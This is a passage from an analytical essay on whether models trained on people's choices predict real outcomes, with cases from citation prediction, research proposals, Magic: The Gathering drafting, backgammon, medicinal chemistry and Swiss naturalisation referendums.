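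Their other objection is that citations take years to accumulate, so reviewers can't see them when making decisions. This is an advantage for a test of prediction, since the outcome has to come after the judgment, but it is hard to know how long to wait. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over an unlimited future, yet they counted citations of 2025 papers in July 2026, between about 7 and 19 months after publication. They acknowledge that some important papers are cited slowly at first. A model trained on early counts will learn to favour work that is cited soon after publication.

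SciJudge's results on online attention also suggest caution. Training on citations improved its predictions of online attention by 8.2 points and of reviewers' ratings by 11.8 points, so what the model learned about well-cited papers also applies to papers that people discuss online, not only to those that reviewers admire.

Using such predictions could distort citations further. If editors gave less prominence to papers with low predicted citations, fewer people would read and cite those papers, making the predictions seem correct. Authors could also rewrite their abstracts to raise their predicted citations. ReviewGuard still had a correlation of 0.741 when given only titles and abstracts, the easiest parts of a paper to change.

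### Ideas before and after the work

Reviewers get much better evidence about a research idea from a completed project than from a description. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed earlier work in which experts had rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either a person or a language model. Each spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

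Ratings of the language model's ideas fell significantly more between the two stages than ratings of the human ideas, on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The language model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures. A preference model trained on the first ratings would have learned to favour the language model's ideas, but the later ratings would not have supported that preference.

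The second set of ratings is also a human judgment, much like the shoppers' ratings after they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, but the reviewers now had experimental results to consider. With only 43 projects, the study provides little evidence about any single type of idea. It shows that ratings based only on a written idea can be wrong in a consistent direction.

Tong and colleagues also used a small version of SciJudge to train a policy that proposes follow-up studies. For each existing paper, the policy wrote eight ideas, SciJudge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. Three leading language models then compared the trained policy's ideas with those of the untrained policy, and their majority vote favoured the trained policy 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from the same language model without citation training, the vote favoured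 the trained policy 73.0% of the time.

Training on citations therefore made the reward model more useful by this measure. But the three judges had to say which idea would get more citations, which is also what the reward model was trained to predict. Nobody carried out the ideas, so it is unknown whether they would keep their advantage in practice.

### Agreement about proposals

*TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choices between proposals that nobody had carried out. The benchmark is unrelated to Zhu and colleagues' study of graphic designs, which has the same name. Ten AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from AI systems, scored 135 proposals written by a language model. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

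Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers from the other pair only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussions. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence preferences with a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals.

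Other researchers agree with an estimated 77% of the benchmark's labels. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate comes from comparing two scores, one for each proposal, each drawn from the two researchers who hadn't discussed that proposal with the original rater. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures describe unusually clear cases and don't apply to proposals in general.

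Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the AI models tested, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the worst agreed with about 41%. Each model's margin of error is about ten points, so most scores are consistent with guessing. Baig and colleagues report in a summary of the work that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies only about 23% on the other 18 pairs. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question improved their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points on average.

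The benchmark has no outcomes, so it can't show whether the preferred proposals would lead to better research.

### One researcher's taste

Since experts disagree so much, a model might do better by learning what a particular researcher likes. Fan and colleagues tried this with seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Each researcher chose between two proposals 25 times, with 15 of the choices used for training and 10 for testing.

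Fifteen choices are far too few to train a network from scratch, so the method starts from a general model. A language model scores each proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The general model then compares two proposals as follows:

score(A,B) = w · [criteria(A) − criteria(B)] + [rules(A) − rules(B)]

Here w is a list of weights, one per criterion, and the rules are adjustments that apply only to certain kinds of proposal. The score is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two proposals reverses its sign. A researcher's choices can change the weights and add personal rules.

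The general model learned from labels made by a panel of language models, not from people's choices. The panel had access to what happened after each proposal, including later literature. Fan and colleagues call the training method privileged hindsight distillation. A "teacher" model with access to this later evidence corrects the instructions that a "student" model follows, and the student is given only what was available at the time of the proposal.

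The finished method correctly predicted 69.3% of the researchers' test choices, with more weight on choices they were confident about. A language model asked directly, with the researcher's 15 choices in its prompt, scored 47.9%. For both, a prediction counted as correct only if it was right with the proposals in either order, which gives the antisymmetric method a built-in advantage.

The personalised method got most of its accuracy from the general model, which scored 68.0% without any personal choices. Adding personal choices raised accuracy by 1.3 points, or about one of the 70 test choices. They helped more when a smaller language model did the scoring, raising accuracy from 53.8% to 61.3%. When SciJudge, a model of citations, supplied the general judgments instead, the personalised method scored 64.4%, so SciJudge was a usable but weaker starting point.

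In a separate study, Fan and colleagues tested whether learned taste predicts which proposals people explore. Twenty researchers from several fields used a system that ranked proposals for them and recorded whether they ignored each one (0 points), inspected it (1), refined it (2) or adopted it (3). When the personalised method and a prompted language model ranked proposals differently, the system showed one proposal favoured by each, side by side and in random order.

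The personalised method's proposals scored 0.125 points higher on average than those of a prompted language model, and won 68.4% of the comparisons that weren't tied. This links choices to later behaviour, and the researchers didn't know which method had suggested each proposal. But this comparison didn't include the general model, so it doesn't show that learning personal taste caused the improvement. Adopting a proposal is also another choice by the same person, and is weak evidence of whether the research would succeed.

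### Choosing experiments by their results

Foster and colleagues' "research preference models" help an AI agent decide which machine-learning experiment to run next. They don't predict people's preferences. The agent writes 15 versions of a program, and a language model compares them in a knockout tournament, using their plans and code and the scores of earlier attempts. The agent runs only the winner. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

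The test covered 20 tasks, with ten 24-hour runs per task. On a scale where 1 equals the best published result, the agent averaged 0.684 when it picked among the programs at random and 0.711 with the language model's help. A second version, which could run small pilot experiments before choosing, reached 0.729. Running all 15 programs and keeping the one with the highest hidden test score would have given 0.759, not counting the time for the extra runs. The two versions achieved 36% and 60% of that possible gain over random choice.

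The score here is strictly an outcome, because a program computes it from the results without any reviewer's judgement. Both versions also matched the unaided agent's final performance after about 15 hours. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can recognise promising experiments, but it can't show that human choices contain the same information, because Foster and colleagues didn't train the model on human choices.

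Judging research by its results can also change who appears to be better at research. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight machine-learning problems, and the same AI programmer carried out everyone's instructions. The study measured how much computing time each needed to reach a given score. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

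On the safety proposals, by contrast, every model did much worse than the researchers. The two tests used different models and very different tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, so a model could learn from one experiment before designing the next, whereas models had to judge the safety proposals without any results. The safety benchmark also counts any departure from the researchers' preferences as an error, so a model with better foresight than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

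## Choices and outcomes in games, chemistry and voting

A game ends with a winner, which is a clearer outcome than a citation count. Referendums have official results, and laboratories can measure how a molecule behaves. Researchers have modelled people's choices in all three fields, but they haven't always checked the choices against the outcomes:

| Field | Choices | Model | Outcome | Link from choices to outcome |
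|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic: The Gathering | The card a player took from a pack | Network that compares cards in light of those already held | Games won with the deck | Mostly assumed, with some indirect evidence |
| Backgammon | An expert's moves | Network with tied weights that compares positions | Games won | Tested in play |
| Medicinal chemistry | A chemist's pick between two molecules | Network that scores each molecule | Laboratory or clinical results | Assumed |
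| Swiss naturalisation | Survey answers about pairs of applicants | Estimated effect of each characteristic | Referendum votes | Tested |

### Learning from the card a player took

Magic: The Gathering is a card game with thousands of different cards. In a draft, eight players each open a pack of about 15 cards, take one card and pass the rest to a neighbour. They keep taking and passing cards until the packs are empty, then open the next round of packs, for three rounds in total. Each player then builds a deck from about half the cards they took and plays games with it. Most cards have one of five colours and most decks use only two, so a strong red card is little use to a player who is collecting blue and white.

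Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2021), in *Predicting Human Card Selection in Magic*, used 107,949 drafts from a website that simulates drafting. They counted a player's pick of one card from a pack of 15 as 14 pairwise choices, because the player preferred that card to each of the 14 others. The dataset gave them about 218 million pairwise choices.

*A Comparison of Contextual and Non-Contextual Preference Ranking for Set Addition Problems* (2021) compares two ways of learning from players' card choices. A twin network scores the player's cards plus the card taken, then uses the same weights to score the player's cards plus a card passed up. It is trained like a scalar reward model, with whole collections of cards as the options.

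A triplet network runs three times, on the cards already held, the card taken and a card passed up. It turns each into an embedding and treats a short distance to the cards held as a good fit. The loss for one comparison is

loss = max(distance to card taken − distance to card passed up + 1, 0)

If the card taken is 0.4 away and the card passed up is 1.1 away, the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero when the card passed up is at least 1 further away than the card taken. Both networks are antisymmetric and, for a given collection, transitive.

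On new packs from the same website, the triplet network picked the same card as the player 83.8% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the twin network, 48.7% for an earlier neural network and 22% for random picks. The triplet network's embeddings had 256 numbers, while the twin network gave each collection a single score. With embeddings of only two numbers, the triplet network fell to 53.7%, so its advantage depended on using larger embeddings.

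The 83.8% may also be due in large part to the simulated drafts. *Contrastive Learning of Preferences with a Contextual InfoNCE Loss* (2024), by the same researchers, used logs of real drafts with different cards. A triplet network got 67.2% on these, and a method that compared the card taken with all the others in the pack at once got 68.8%.

### What the card embeddings contained

The networks in the 2021 experiments received only an identity number for each card, with no text, colour or rules. When Bertram and colleagues plotted the triplet network's embeddings, cards of the same colour formed clusters, and many two-colour cards lay between the clusters of their colours. The network must have learned these groupings from the picks, since players who hold red cards tend to take more red cards.

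The embeddings also reflected how much players wanted each card. The distance from a card to an empty collection correlated with how often players took that card first (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.74). The two rankings sometimes differed. Murder ranked 39th by how often players took it first but 12th by the network, and two expert lists ranked it 9th and 21st. The network ranked Goblin Trashmaster third, while the expert lists ranked it 51st and 112th.

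These comparisons show that a model of choices can recover structure that nobody labelled, but not that the cards it ranks highly win games, because expert lists are also judgments and the simulator didn't include any games. Bertram and colleagues caution that human picks are imperfect and inconsistent, that the data don't include how the decks performed, and that learning only from human examples limits how good a drafting program can become.

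Such a program could still draft better than a typical player because it learns from pooled picks, except where most players make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are hard to test for because, as Bertram (2025) notes in *UrzaGPT*, the full game has no fast simulator, so researchers can't play out drafted decks in large numbers.

### Do players take the cards that win?

The website 17Lands collects logs from people who play Magic online, including their picks and results. In *Optimizing Gameplay Using Data*, a blog post for a data-analysis company, Priest compared picks with results in 1,800 drafts. Cards that players took early tended to have higher win rates, but players took rare cards too early. They usually took Jodah, the Unifier, a card of the highest rarity, after only one or two others, and it won 39% of its matches. They took Wingmantle Chaplain, a more common card, after nearly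 five others, and it won 63%.

Priest gives no correlation, and with only 1,800 drafts the figures for rare cards are noisy (one card had a win rate of 0%). Players also keep the cards they draft, so someone may take a rare card for their collection, which is a sensible choice but a poor guide to winning. Brooks's *Learning to Draft* describes models that learn only from winning players' picks, with a term added to the loss function to counter the overvaluing of rare cards.

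A card's win rate depends partly on the decks that include it. Suppose a card contributes nothing, but only players with strong decks include it, and those decks win 60% of their games. The card's win rate will also be 60%. *Embarrassingly Causal* (Ramos, 2026) explains that this kind of confounding affects the statistics players rely on most, including a card's win rate in games where the player drew it. Players draw more cards in long games, so that figure also depends on which decks do well in long games. Ramos still defends using these statistics for early picks, on the grounds that nobody doubts picks affect results. But a player can know that picks matter without knowing which of two cards is better, and players aren't necessarily wrong when their pick order differs from the win rates.

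Evidence that outcomes predict choices is also hard to interpret. In *Learning With Generalised Card Representations for "Magic: The Gathering"* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2024), a network trained on one set of cards predicted 42.1% of picks from unfamiliar sets when given 16 statistics about each card's use, and 33.6% when given the card's printed features and text. The statistics included win rates and pick rates, and the pick rates alone might explain the higher accuracy.

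### Models trained on the results

Rigaux and Kashima (2026), in *Predicting Drafted Deck Strength for "Magic: the Gathering"*, trained a network on game results to predict how often a deck will win from the sequence of packs and picks and the player's rank. Each deck plays until it has seven wins or three losses, so luck has a large effect on its record. The researchers estimate that even predictions based on every deck's true chance of winning would have a correlation of only about 0.23 with the observed records. By the arcsine formula for random pairs, someone using those predictions would pick the deck with the better record about 57% of the time.

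The network came close to this limit on sets of cards it had trained on. On an unfamiliar set its correlation was 0.09, which rose to 0.16 after further training on four days of results from that set. So draft records contain information about winning. Some of that information may reflect the player's skill, because skilled players draft differently and also play better. The network learned from results, so its success doesn't show that a model trained to predict picks would also predict wins. Based on these correlations, testing such a model would take a great many drafts.

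*DraftFM* (Ward, 2026) sets up a test of this kind. Ward trained a model on 149 million picks from 29 sets, using only each card's public description, and it predicted 51% to 60% of picks in three other sets. Ward then retrained it on all 32 sets and published the model's ranking of the cards in a new set, based on *The Hobbit*, about 36 hours before people could draft the set online in August 2026.

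The model's rank correlations with six expert reviewers ranged from 0.40 to 0.64, while the reviewers' correlations with one another ranged from 0.49 to 0.79. Ward stresses that these correlations measure agreement between forecasts, and commits to comparing all the forecasts with the actual results, whatever the comparison shows. If the model's and reviewers' rankings both favor rare cards, as the players' choices do, they could agree and still be wrong about which cards win.

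### An expert's moves and the results of games

Backgammon is easy to simulate, so Gerald Tesauro could train networks on both experts' choices and the outcomes of games. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1989), he showed a network pairs of positions, one produced by an expert's move and the other by a legal move the expert had rejected for the same roll of the dice. The network had two halves with identical weights, one for each position, and their connections to the output had opposite signs. The output therefore depended on the difference between two scores, as in the later DirectRanker.

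Neurogammon chose its moves with networks trained this way on 400 games in which Tesauro had played both sides. It beat other programs to win the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, which is direct evidence that preferences learned from choices can carry over to outcomes. It helped that Tesauro was skilled and chose his moves in order to win.

Tesauro's next program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself, as he describes in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). Its network estimates the chance of winning from a position. If it estimates 55% after one move and 62% after the next, training raises the earlier estimate slightly. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Over many games, the results affect the estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

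A network trained on an expert's moves can learn which option is better without waiting for the game's result, which depends partly on the dice. But the moves don't show how much better that option is or how likely the player is to win, and the network also learns any mistakes the expert makes. Game results do show what wins, but they are a much noisier signal because a player can make good moves and still lose, so a network needs many more games to learn from them.

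TD-Gammon needed hundreds of thousands of training games. A version given only the layout of the board played about as well as Neurogammon, which also had features designed by hand. Adding those features made TD-Gammon much stronger. A later version trained on 1.5 million games and then lost a 40-game match by one point to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. TD-Gammon and Neurogammon differed in the amount of training as well as its source, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of learning from game results alone.

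The clearest evidence for learning from results comes from the opening. For certain rolls, experts had long preferred a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon chose splitting instead, and tournament players largely adopted it. A network trained to imitate the earlier experts would have learned to slot. Bertram and colleagues suggest that their own method could likewise be trained on data from self-play wherever a program can evaluate the result automatically.

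### Chemists' choices between molecules

Drug developers can't collect outcomes as quickly as a program that plays millions of games against itself. Making and testing one molecule can take weeks, and most candidates never reach a patient. Chemists therefore rely heavily on judgment when deciding which molecules to pursue.

Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) modelled this judgment in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*. Over several months, 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis made more than 5,000 choices, each time picking the molecule they preferred from a pair. The resulting model, MolSkill, scores each molecule separately and predicts the choice from the difference between the two scores. As the data grew, its area under the ROC curve rose from about 0.60 to 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

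Chemists often disagreed with one another. In pilot rounds, their agreement was 0.32 to 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chemists who saw the same pair again agreed more with their own earlier choices, at about 0.6. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect lasting differences in taste, which a single shared score can't represent.

Choung and colleagues found correlations below 0.4 between the MolSkill score and the standard computed properties they checked, including QED, a common measure of how much a molecule resembles known drugs. So MolSkill captured something that these properties don't measure. The low correlations don't show whether this is habit or knowledge about which structures cause trouble.

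The researchers used the score to prioritise compounds, to identify the fragments that chemists like or dislike, and to steer a program that generates new molecules. These uses show that the score is practical, but the study did not test whether molecules with better scores were more effective, safer or easier to make in the laboratory. A fair test would have to include molecules that chemists disliked, because a company that makes only the ones that score well will never find out how the others would have performed.

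### Survey answers and Swiss referendums

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and voted by secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) checks survey answers against these votes.

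They surveyed people from the same population about invented applicants. They randomly varied the characteristics described in the leaflets, such as country of origin, education and years in Switzerland. This let them estimate how much each characteristic changed support for an applicant and compare that with its effect in the referendums. The most accurate survey design they tried showed two applicants side by side, and its estimates were within two percentage points of the referendum effects on average.

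The match is close even though the people answering the survey knew that nothing depended on their answers. But the most accurate design let them accept or reject both applicants, whereas most preference data come from people who had to pick one option. The test also concerned average effects across many people, which are much easier to estimate than one person's vote.

The case is favourable mainly because survey respondents and referendum voters answered nearly the same question. The two groups were similar, and both judged applicants from short descriptions without having to predict anything. A referendum result has legal consequences, but it is still a sum of preferences. It doesn't show whether the applicants whom voters accepted later did better in Switzerland than those they rejected. That question is closer to the one people face when they use a preference model to predict which drug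 will work or which paper will matter.
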